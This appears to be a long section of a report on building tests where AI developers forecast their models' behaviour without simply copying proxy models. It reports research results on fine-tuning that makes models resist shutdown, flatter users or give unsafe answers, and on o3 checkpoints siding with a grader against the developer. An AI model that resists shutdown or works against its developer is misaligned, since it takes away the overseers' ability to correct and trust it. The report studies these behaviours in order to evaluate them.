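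The datasets that no AI reader predicted are the most useful to an administrator, since 47% of them failed to affect at least one of the five models. Some of those failures may be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues later retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from an extended collection, only 66% passed the test for their intended effect again. Those that failed mostly had weaker effects the first time. If the datasets that no AI reader predicted also tend to have weaker effects, that could partly explain why they transfer less often.

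The extended collection uses a stricter rule because ordinary fine-tuning alone raised some behaviours above the original threshold. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on random samples of ordinary data, and now require an effect more than three standard deviations above the average of those models. Even under this rule, 96% of the datasets they tested caused at least one other behaviour, and 71% caused resistance to shutdown. Whether a dataset from this collection will make a model resist shutdown is therefore an easy test question.

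Some side effects follow a formula closely enough to make them poor questions for the same reason. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them on others. The rates in the two subjects were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

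where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medical and home-repair questions. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions should then give them to about 54% of home-repair questions.

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. A forecaster who knows how the target behaves in the trained subject can therefore use other models to predict much of its behaviour in other subjects. One exception was a pair of subjects for which β was 0.16 for an OLMo model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. Fine-tuning only the last three layers also usually lowered β for unsafe answers, so a forecaster who relies on the standard line could get a question about an unusual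 training method wrong.

### Effects that small models did not reproduce

A 2025 study of "weird generalization" reported that fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds made it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The Anthropic fellows who trained a model to predict its own fine-tuning looked for similar examples. They tried nine cases from the earlier work and built new datasets, such as harmless facts about 50 historical figures, to see whether a model would adopt the rest of a figure's character.

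Researchers working with models of up to 14 billion weights could not reproduce any effect that a person would find truly unpredictable. They suspect their models were too small, since the original study used much larger ones, but they also ran out of time. Lourie and colleagues' results on tuning are a reason not to conclude too much from a short search.

Ye and colleagues found other datasets that gave a nineteenth-century persona to a model with only 1.7 billion weights. Small models can therefore show this behaviour, even if training on bird names doesn't produce it in them. An administrator could use the bird names as a candidate question, after confirming that the target shows the effect and that well-tuned small models don't.

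### A selection procedure

No kind of behaviour is guaranteed to defeat proxies, so an administrator has to test each question. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that a trend which is predictable in one experimental set-up may not be in another, so the selection also has to be repeated for each new target. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Collect many more candidate questions than the test needs, including ordinary ones.
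2. Run several well-tuned proxies on all of them, including different sizes and different model families.
3. Run the target several times on each question, and drop questions whose answer keeps changing.
4. Keep a mixture of questions on which the proxies' answers are no guide to the target's.
5. Check the mixture with proxies that played no part in choosing it.

For the first step, the administrator can search for behaviours nobody has thought to list. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing a model's answers before and after a change such as fine-tuning. One AI reads some of the answers and proposes a difference between the two versions. Another AI tests the proposal by using it to guess which version wrote each answer to new prompts. A statistical correction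 limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. When Pope and colleagues secretly gave a model one of 36 personalities, the method identified the personality in every run.

It may seem better to keep only the questions that every proxy gets wrong. But a forecaster who knows that rule can run a proxy and submit the opposite of each answer, which would be right every time. They could learn the rule from the administrator's published procedure or from the results of earlier tests. If a proxy is right on a share r of the questions, and equally reliable whether it answers yes or no, a forecaster who knows r can achieve an expected Brier score of

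r × (1 − r)

This is zero if the proxy is always right or always wrong. Its worst value is 0.25, when the proxy is right half the time. Answering 0.5 to everything would give the same value.

Being right half the time isn't quite enough, because one of the proxy's answers may still be informative. Suppose the target's answer is yes on 20 of 100 questions. A proxy that answers yes to all 20 of those and to 50 others is right on exactly 50 questions, but whenever it answers no, the target's answer is certain to be no. The administrator should instead choose questions so that the target is equally likely to say yes whatever the proxy says:

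| | Target: yes | Target: no |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: yes | 20 | 20 |
| Proxy: no | 30 | 30 |

Forecasters with several proxies can also look for patterns, such as the target answering yes whenever two proxies disagree. The administrator should therefore fit the best rule they can find for combining the proxies, then confirm on separate questions that the rule does no better than the base rate. A small set of questions can't establish this precisely. With 100 questions, a proxy that gets 40 to 60 right is consistent with chance.

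The administrator can only rule out proxies it has run. A developer may have smaller copies and earlier checkpoints that resemble the target more closely than any public model, and these may still give accurate predictions on the mixture unless the developer provides them for the selection. The procedure also produces the target's results before anyone submits a forecast, so the administrator has to keep them secret.

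### How many apparent mispredictions are real

Selecting questions that proxies get wrong also selects questions on which the recorded answer is wrong. Suppose an administrator has 2,000 candidate questions. The proxy's answer is truly wrong on 15% of them, the recorded result for the target is wrong on 5%, and the two kinds of error are independent.

| | Recorded result right | Recorded result wrong |
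|---|---|---|
| Proxy truly right (1,700) | 1,615 | 85 |
| Proxy truly wrong (300) | 285 | 15 |

The proxy appears to be wrong when it disagrees with the recorded result. That happens on 285 questions where the proxy is truly wrong and on 85 where it is right, a total of 370, so 23% of the apparent mispredictions are spurious. In general, if p is the proxy's true error rate and w is the share of wrong records,

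spurious share = (1 − p)w / [(1 − p)w + p(1 − w)]

Spurious questions do more harm than ordinary noise because a forecaster who understands the target loses marks for answering them correctly, while one who reverses the proxy's answers gains marks.

Repeating the target's runs removes most of the errors if they are random. With three independent runs and a majority vote, the share of wrong records falls from 5% to about 0.7%, and the share of apparent mispredictions that are spurious falls from 23% to about 4%. Repeats matter most for fine-tuning questions, where each one requires a new training run and the results are less stable. If 20% of records were wrong, about 59% of the apparent mispredictions would be spurious. Ye and colleagues' retraining results suggest that a 20% error rate is possible for weak effects.

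Repeating a measurement doesn't help when it is wrong in the same way each time. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the model with the largest apparent rise in misbehaviour also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. The judge may have scored its answers as misbehaviour partly because they were less competent, and running the same judge again would repeat any such error. The administrator needs a person or a different judge to check a sample of the questions that proxies seem to get wrong.

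### Whether hard questions represent the behaviours that matter

A developer could do well on the selected questions and badly on others that matter more. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, give some reason for concern. They fine-tuned models from two families on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven related datasets throughout training. A model that improves on the original task will usually improve on the others too, so they first subtracted the score they would expect:

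residual = score on a new dataset − score expected from performance on the original task

The study then tested whether a model that did better than expected on one new dataset also did better than expected on another. Results on the same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, with no clear trend by size or family. After fine-tuning, one model with 30 billion weights scored 86.0% on one new dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers only one type of task and no model larger than 32 billion weights, but it suggests that a few hard tests can't stand in for all the others.

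The form of the test also matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models with 6.9 billion weights on extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment with a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and both then trained on reasoning.

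On multiple-choice questions close to those documents, the copies differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the smaller models. In realistic conversations they did not differ consistently, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. Their average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model acted as an agent. A forecaster relying on the smaller models would therefore have predicted the direction of the multiple-choice results but been misled about realistic use. OpenAI changed the stage of training and the later training as well as the model, so it isn't clear why the results differed from those of the smaller models.

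Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since a line fitted to some models worked fairly well for others. However, their models and subjects were much more alike, and they used the same type of test throughout. Results seem to carry over much more reliably between similar situations than between different ones, so an administrator should choose questions in the form that matters for release, such as long conversations or work as an agent, even though these cost more to run.

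Even with suitable questions, a score on the mixture does not estimate accuracy across all candidate questions. Suppose a proxy answers 85% of the candidates correctly, and the administrator keeps equal numbers that it gets right and wrong. A forecaster who answers 90% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly would score 70% on the mixture, while copying the proxy would score 50%. But across all candidates, the forecaster would be right 84% of the time (0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50%), slightly less often than the proxy.

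An administrator can deal with this by adding a random sample of the candidates and reporting its score separately. It should also select behaviours for their potential harm before looking at how the proxies performed. Otherwise it could drop every question about whether the model helps build weapons because small models predict the answers well. A regulator still needs those answers, even if the questions add little to a test of understanding.

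## Compute caps and comparison at equal cost

Choosing questions that proxies get wrong works only against proxies that the administrator has run. Chan also suggested limiting forecasters' compute so that they can't run a good proxy. The cap has to be below the compute a useful proxy needs but high enough for honest analysis, such as studying the training data. For some kinds of question, no cap meets both conditions.

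### What proxies cost

A common rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model performs two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. During training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Running a finished model needs only the first two, so it takes about 2 × weights × tokens operations.

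Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 80 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fine-tuning takes far less compute. The datasets that Ye and colleagues collected have about 150 examples each. If each example has 500 tokens and training makes three passes over the dataset, fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about six seconds on the same chip.

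The table also lists other things a forecaster might do. The last row assumes a dense target model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| Step | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Put 4,000 questions of 100 tokens to a 1.7-billion-weight model | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tune that model on 150 examples, three passes | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6 seconds |
| Have an AI with 100 billion weights read the 150 examples once | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 38 seconds |
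| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples, one pass | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 9 minutes |
| Train a 1-billion-weight model from scratch | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 hours |
| Train small models with 1/300 of the target's compute | 4 × 10²³ | 32 years |

The real times would be longer, because short runs rarely use a chip's full capacity, but the order of the rows would probably stay the same.

A cap of 10¹⁸ operations, about 40 minutes on one chip, would rule out the last two rows. It would still let a forecaster fine-tune the 1.7-billion-weight model on more than 400 datasets. To stop even one such run, the administrator would have to set the cap below 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would also stop the forecaster from having a large AI model read the dataset once. In general, reading a dataset once takes more compute than fine-tuning a proxy on it for three passes if the model reading it has over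 nine times as many weights as the proxy. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster relied on two large AI models, so a cap low enough to block fine-tuned proxies would probably block that forecaster too.

The administrator could cap training and leave reading uncapped. The cap would stop forecasters from fine-tuning proxies, but they could still put the test questions to existing checkpoints and sibling models, or fill in a public score table, which takes almost no compute. The cap would also stop an honest forecaster from training a few small models to check a theory about Welsh and Breton refusals.

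A compute cap is therefore useful mainly when forecasters would have to pretrain the proxy from scratch. Even then, the right cap depends on the task. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that solved about 76% of a set of visual puzzles, which is in the range of much larger models. Training it from scratch and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. A specialised model like this would be a poor copy of a general-purpose target, but a forecaster could learn from it that the puzzles don't require a large model.

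A tight compute cap can also leave forecasters with badly tuned proxies rather than no proxies at all. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that badly tuned proxies may show no trend or a false one. An administrator could then mistake the resulting poor forecast for the forecaster's lack of understanding.

### Runs made before the test, and falling costs

A cap that applies during the test doesn't affect what the developer has already run, including the small models it trained while planning the target. A regulator could count earlier runs towards the cap, but it would need to know about all of them, and developers would then have a reason to do less research.

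The administrator can make old results less useful by asking about new situations, such as fine-tuning on a dataset that nobody had when the developer ran its experiments. But the developer can still answer such a question with a short fine-tuning run on a proxy model. Most of the compute-intensive runs are finished before the test begins, and the remaining runs use too little compute for a cap to prevent them.

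A cap that works will need regular revision, because training methods keep improving. Suppose a useful proxy takes 10²⁰ operations today, the cap is 10¹⁹, and better methods divide the number of operations needed by three each year. The proxy will fit under the cap in about two years. A cap in dollars would fail sooner, because chips also become cheaper.

### A contest with a time limit and hidden data

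The organisers of a 2020 contest on predicting generalisation had to deal with many of these problems. It used generalisation in the textbook sense. Entrants wrote code that took an image classifier and its training images and produced a number, which was supposed to be higher for classifiers with a larger generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = error rate on new images − error rate on training images

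*Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that there were 550 classifiers in eight tasks. Nearly all of them made almost no errors on their training images, so entrants couldn't rank them by training accuracy. But two models with the same design could differ in accuracy on new images by up to 20 percentage points.

Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), the organisers ran each team's code without internet access on classifiers the team had never seen. In the first phase, the code had to process each classifier in about five minutes on average, and entries that exceeded the limit scored zero. In the final phase, the code had to meet that limit on the earlier classifiers, then ran on new ones with no time limit. Teams could not include copies of public datasets to look up answers.

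The score gave no credit for predictions that could be made from a classifier's settings alone. Code that only counted layers would score zero, even if deeper networks generalised better. The organisers grouped classifiers with the same settings and measured how much information the code's ranking gave about the true ranking within each group. They repeated this for different combinations of settings and kept the lowest result. On a scale from 0 to 100, code that puts 79% of pairs in the right order scores about 26, if both orders are equally common and equally easy to predict.

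The time limit left little room for training new classifiers, and the hidden data prevented entrants from looking up results. But entrants could still make substitute test images from the training images. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), averaged pairs of training images with the same label, such as two photographs of cats, and counted how often the classifier misclassified the blend. They multiplied this by a measure of how tightly each class clustered in the network's internal activity. On one practice task with images of house numbers, the blended-image measure alone scored 22.8, the clustering measure alone 8.0, and the product 32.1. On the four final tasks, the product scored between 9.2 and 44.0.

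The next two teams used similar substitutes. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, who placed second, flipped, cropped and recoloured the training images and penalised classifiers whose predictions changed (*Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, 2021). The third-placed team also blended images, and had to simplify its method because the final tasks had more classes (*Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, 2020).

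After the contest, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, trained an image generator on each task's training images, used it to produce a new labelled set, and tested the classifiers on that set. This beat the top three teams' methods on four of the six tasks they tried. They left out two other tasks because the generator was hard to train on them. They also cite a later method that trains the same network more than once and measures how often the copies' predictions differ on unlabelled test images. That method uses proxy models and would probably have exceeded the contest's time limit.

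A test set made by the generator gives a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy. But as *Input margins can predict generalization too* notes, this method doesn't link any feature of a classifier to how well it generalises, so it is a poor way to find out why a classifier is accurate. Jiang and colleagues had hoped the contest would test theories of why networks generalise, though they also welcomed methods with no theory behind them.

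### Scoring forecasts against the proxy

An administrator who can't keep proxies out can allow them and give credit only for improving on them. A skill score does this in the same way as the one for training curves, with Brier scores in place of errors:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / proxy baseline's Brier score)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than copying the proxy, and negative for worse ones.

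Suppose that, in the earlier example of five fraudulent email requests, a smaller sibling of the target complied with the Welsh request 80% of the time and with the others less often. Forecaster A ran no experiments and gave the same forecasts as before. Forecaster B saw the sibling's results and copied them for every request except the Welsh one. B lowered that forecast to 0.2, knowing that the target's safety training included Welsh refusals and the sibling's didn't.

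| Request | Did the target comply? | Proxy | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Web search | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Welsh | No | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Spread over ten messages | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Security training | No | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.064 |
| **Skill** | | 0 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

B does best by combining a small experiment with knowledge of how the two models differ. A ban on proxies would have prevented that, and scoring on accuracy alone would also have given B credit for the four copied forecasts.

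The baseline has to be the best forecast anyone could make mechanically from the proxy. In the rough calculation for Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a fixed adjustment improved a copier's Brier score from about 0.22 to about 0.15. If the administrator used the unadjusted results as the baseline, that copier would get a skill score of 0.32 without knowing anything about the target.

Dividing by the baseline's score also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose a test has one question, the proxy's forecast is 0.8, and the forecaster thinks the true probability is 0.5. If the behaviour occurs, the baseline's score is only 0.04, so any error greatly lowers the forecaster's skill score. If it doesn't occur, the baseline's score is 0.64, and the same error lowers the skill score much less. The forecaster therefore maximises their expected skill score by reporting 0.94. The incentive is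 weaker with many questions, because the baseline's total then depends less on any one outcome. To remove it completely, the administrator can subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the baseline's instead of dividing.

Skill is also unstable when the proxy is nearly perfect. If the baseline has a Brier score of 0.010 and the forecaster has 0.015, both have predicted the target very well, but the forecaster's skill is −0.5. The administrator should publish both Brier scores alongside the skill so that readers don't mistake this for a bad forecast.

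### Forecasts at several compute levels

A fair comparison gives the forecaster and the proxy the same amount of compute. Otherwise a forecaster could appear skilful just by running a bigger proxy than the administrator did. The administrator can ask for forecasts at several levels of compute instead of choosing one cap. The forecaster submits one set before running any experiments, a second after using a small amount of compute, and a third after using a large amount. The administrator compares each set with the predictions of the best proxy that could be run with the same compute. For the first set, which uses no compute, the baseline is the base rate.

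Suppose two developers get these results:

| Compute (operations) | Baseline's Brier score | Developer A | A's skill | Developer B | B's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Developer A knows things about its model that nobody could learn from small experiments, but anyone could learn them by training a large proxy. Developer B can't predict much unaided, but it interprets large experiments better than a copier would. A regulator who worries about emergencies, when nobody has 80 hours to train a proxy, should prefer A, while one who worries about whether a developer learns from its own research might prefer B. A test with only one cap would have made B look ignorant if the cap were 10¹⁶, or A if it were 10²⁰.

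This arrangement still depends on honest reporting, because a developer could secretly run the large experiment first and present the result as its unaided forecast. If the forecaster is a program, the administrator can prevent this by running the program itself. For example, Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which accepted entries from September to November 2026, asked for code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers ran the code against answers they had never released and calculated a Brier score for each system. But a regulator can't use this method to test what a developer's staff understand, because the forecasters are then people.

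Counting compute is also difficult. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to predict neural networks' behaviour from their weights, ran a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts AI competitions. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of small random networks within a fixed number of operations. Each entry's score was its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with that share counted as at least one half so that entrants gained nothing from inaccurate answers that used very little compute.

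At first, entrants could do calculations outside the official counting software, and the time these took counted towards their compute use. For the second phase, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* prohibited this and listed ways of computing that the software would miss, such as running other code while a counted operation was in progress. Entrants could still use files they had computed beforehand. These files can't contain the answers, because the final ranking uses newly generated networks, but they can contain general corrections, and there is no limit on the compute used to find them.

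### The matching sampling principle

The Center's own research concerns a more precise version of the same comparison. Suppose someone wants to know the average output of a network over random inputs, such as how often a model does something catastrophic. They can run the network on k random inputs and take the average. The expected squared error is

squared error = variance of the outputs / k

so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. This is hopeless for very rare events. If a catastrophe happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, nobody will see one by sampling.

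Someone who understands the network may need far fewer runs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the three chances separately takes only about 3 million samples, and multiplying them gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸.

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding can always do at least as well as sampling at the same cost. It says that every type of network has an estimator with three properties, provided the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure, no longer than roughly the length of the network's own description:

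1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on k inputs.
2. Its expected squared error is no larger than that of k random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

The Center has no formal definition of the third property. Loosely, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs tried are typical of the rest. Suppose a network takes ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until somebody supplies a better explanation.

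An early version of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the network's average output, much like a leaked answer in a prediction test. The Center therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and the explanation is too short to list all the answers in advance.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts about a network have no deeper explanation. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check only 512, a mechanistic estimator can do only slightly better than sampling. The Alignment Research Center expects much larger gains over sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

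### The 2026 result for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for untrained networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The estimator takes the random weights of a particular network and predicts that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

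With a single unit, for example, someone can do this without running any inputs. If the unit's input is a standard normal number and it replaces negative values with zero, calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average output over 100 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.06. In a full network, the units in a layer depend on each other and their combined distribution is not quite normal, so Wu and colleagues track the averages, the correlations and a series of finer corrections from layer to layer.

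For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the times needed to reach a squared error of about ε² are proportional to

sampling: n²/ε²

mechanistic estimate: n/ε²

The mechanistic method is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant, if the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof covers units whose outputs are polynomial functions of their inputs. The experiments used the more common units that replace negative values with zero, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In these experiments, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

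The mechanistic method does worse as networks become deeper. The contest's first phase used 32-layer networks, and AIcrowd reports that the best entries were mostly variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, attributes this to small errors in the estimated averages, which build up from layer to layer. A simple version of the method ended with about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. A more detailed version was 46 times better than its baseline at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32.

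Several of the strongest published entries combined the two approaches. One team used the weights to find units that were almost always on or off, calculated their effects directly, and used its samples on the uncertain ones. This suggests that knowing the network's structure helps, whether or not the method also uses samples. However, the top-ranked entrants published nothing, so their methods may have differed. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

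### What the principle leaves out

Random networks have no learned behaviour to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimates are hard to produce for trained networks, even tiny ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the center's plan, which is to identify structure as training adds it to the weights and pass it to the estimator.

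The inputs also need an exact mathematical description. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics as suitable cases. Nobody has such a description of the requests that users will send to a chatbot, so an administrator would have to use a formal approximation, which brings back the problem of choosing representative questions.

Even a perfect estimator might not show that a developer's staff understand their model. The Center expects the explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly as hard for people to read. A regulator could still use the estimates to decide whether to allow a release, but the staff might be unable to answer a what-if question without running the estimator again.

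The principle's main limit for prediction tests is that it concerns the outputs of a network that already exists. Many of the questions that tempt forecasters to use proxies are about the effects of further training, such as whether a dataset will make a model flatter its users. The Center has a version in which an algorithm builds the explanation alongside the training run, using about as much compute as the run itself, but the developer has to fine-tune the model to get that explanation and could then run the test on the fine-tuned model instead.

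## Limits on access and the timing of forecasts

Besides capping compute, the administrator can limit which models forecasters can run. Chan's suggestions include giving forecasters less contact with the target model, a vaguer description of the test and less time. Each of these limits prevents the use of some proxy models but also makes honest forecasting harder.

### Keeping forecasters away from the models

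Forecasters who can't use the target can't try similar questions on it, but they can still run the exact test on every other model. In the comparison of 12 models described earlier, this was usually more informative than running the target on an imitation of the test. Honest forecasters also lose the chance to study the target's internal activity or find out why it refuses something. An administrator can reduce this loss by letting staff study the target freely until the questions exist, then blocking access.

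Withholding checkpoints prevents the developer's staff from using them as close proxies for the model being tested, but the staff have usually seen some of what the checkpoints did. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* describes how researchers watch the start of a training run and stop it early if it looks unpromising. They will still remember what they saw, so a ban only prevents them from running new queries on old checkpoints.

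The ban matters less when behaviour changes late in training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one 87%. A forecast copied from the earlier checkpoint would have been 47 percentage points too low.

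Withholding sibling models stops a developer from copying its forecasts from smaller versions of its own model, but the developer can still use public models from other companies. Withholding siblings also stops staff from comparing two of them to find out what a change in training did, which is one of the best ways to test an explanation.

### Saying less about the test

A forecaster who has only a general description can't run any model on the real questions, so they have to write substitutes. This makes forecasts less precise, and GPT-5's forecasts from descriptions missed benchmark scores by about 15 points. However, Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at ranking. It correctly predicted which of two parts of the same benchmark the target model would do better on well over half the time, and more often when the true gap was large. An administrator who gives only descriptions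 should therefore ask which of two situations will produce more of a behaviour, rather than for exact rates.

A description can also leave out a detail that determines the answer. People who checked 60 of Park and colleagues' descriptions against the original papers rated them 3.94 out of 5 for preserving detail, the lowest of three ratings. If a description of the fraudulent email test didn't mention Welsh, even a forecaster who knew how the target handles Welsh would get that question wrong.

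Hiding names takes less effort. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid them from GPT-5.5 by using labels such as "Benchmark A". These labels make it harder to recall published results, but the forecaster can still calculate an estimate from the scores.

The administrator could instead show forecasters only part of the test, such as 20 questions chosen at random from 60. If a proxy complies with 30% of those 20, its rate on the full set is probably within about ten points of that, so hiding the other 40 does little to stop someone forecasting an overall rate. Hiding questions works better if they differ in kind from the visible ones and the forecaster has to predict each one separately.

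Withholding part of a training dataset may make honest forecasters only slightly less accurate. Chen and colleagues showed two AI forecasters 50, 100, 200 or 350 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, and both did best with 100. But withholding data may not prevent proxy simulation, because a forecaster can also fine-tune a proxy on 100 examples. The datasets that Ye and colleagues collected caused side effects with only about 150 examples.

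### Deadlines and closed rooms

A short deadline limits how long a run can take, but a developer can still use more compute by splitting the run across many chips. The table shows what would fit into four hours, assuming the same chip as in the earlier cost estimates and runs that split perfectly.

| Stand-in | Closed room | One outside chip | 1,000 outside chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered results of earlier runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
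| Small model fine-tuned on the new data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Billion-weight model trained from scratch | No | No (83 hours) | Yes (5 minutes) |
| Small models trained with 1/300 of the target's compute | No | No (32 years) | No (12 days) |

With 100,000 chips, even the computation in the last row would take under three hours. Real runs split less efficiently across chips, but a deadline can't prevent a large developer from running a proxy simulation if its staff can use its computers.

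Testing forecasters in a monitored room without outside computing prevents any new proxy runs. It also prevents honest forecasters from checking a theory with a small experiment, so their scores depend on what they learned beforehand. If the administrator provides an AI model to help them read the dataset, that model can also answer the test questions, so the administrator should treat it as a proxy and include its answers in the proxy baseline.

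Closed testing has some official precedent. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, started *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a sequestered environment. This keeps the data away from the models' developers, but a prediction test would also have to keep the forecasters away from computers.

### A schedule with fresh data

The administrator can write a new dataset or set of prompts, collect the forecasts within hours, and only then run the target. Forecasters can read every question in full, and there are no results to leak while they are forecasting.

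Suppose the test asks how fine-tuning on a new dataset will change the target.

| Time | What happens | Stand-ins forecasters can use |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | The developer deposits a copy of the target, and the administrator announces the type of question | Any, but only on guesses about the data |
| The evening before | The administrator finishes the dataset and 60 questions | The same |
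| 09:00 | Forecasters enter the closed room and receive everything | Remembered results and any AI model in the room |
| 13:00 | Forecasters submit sealed forecasts and leave | Any, but too late to help |
| 13:30 | The administrator fine-tunes three copies of the target, tests them and runs its own proxies | |
| A few days later | The administrator opens the forecasts and publishes the data, questions and results | |

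A forecaster can seal a forecast by adding random text to the file and publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The random text stops others from guessing the forecast and checking their guess against the hash. Any later change to the forecast would change the hash.

Without the closed room, this schedule would still prevent leaks, but it wouldn't stop forecasters from quickly fine-tuning a proxy model. Chen and colleagues note that for a completely new dataset, a table of weaker models' results may be empty, which leaves the forecaster with little more than the base rate. But a forecaster with access to one outside chip could add the first result in under a minute, and in their study the first result gave most of the benefit. The schedule protects a new set of prompts even less, because existing models can answer them in seconds.

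Forecasters could also use the two weeks to fine-tune proxies on many datasets they think the administrator might choose. If the administrator has a wide enough range to choose from, forecasters will rarely guess the right dataset, and whatever they learn about datasets in general is ordinary expertise.

A drawback of fresh questions is that the administrator can't first run the target to find out which ones have stable answers. Instead, the administrator can announce a rule in advance, such as dropping any question on which the three copies disagree, and apply it before opening the forecasts.

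The developer may not want to hand over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way round this, which Google DeepMind and its partners tried in August 2026. The encrypted model and questions enter a protected area of a computer, and this area runs only code that both sides have approved. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

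MINT Research reports that the protection added less than 5% to the computing cost, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped certify what the computer had run. That is a weakness if the developer has a reason to make the results match its forecasts. The pilot also only involved querying a finished model, so it hasn't shown that an administrator could fine-tune one this way.

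### When the limits defeat everyone

Chan warns that some limits make even a well-understood model unpredictable, and this applies to Chen and colleagues' benchmark. They told the AI forecasters how they decide whether a rise in bad behaviour counts as a yes, but not the threshold, because calculating it takes six fine-tuning runs on the target. A forecaster could know that flattery would rise by exactly one point and still not know whether the answer was yes. Chen and colleagues didn't test how much this lowered the scores.

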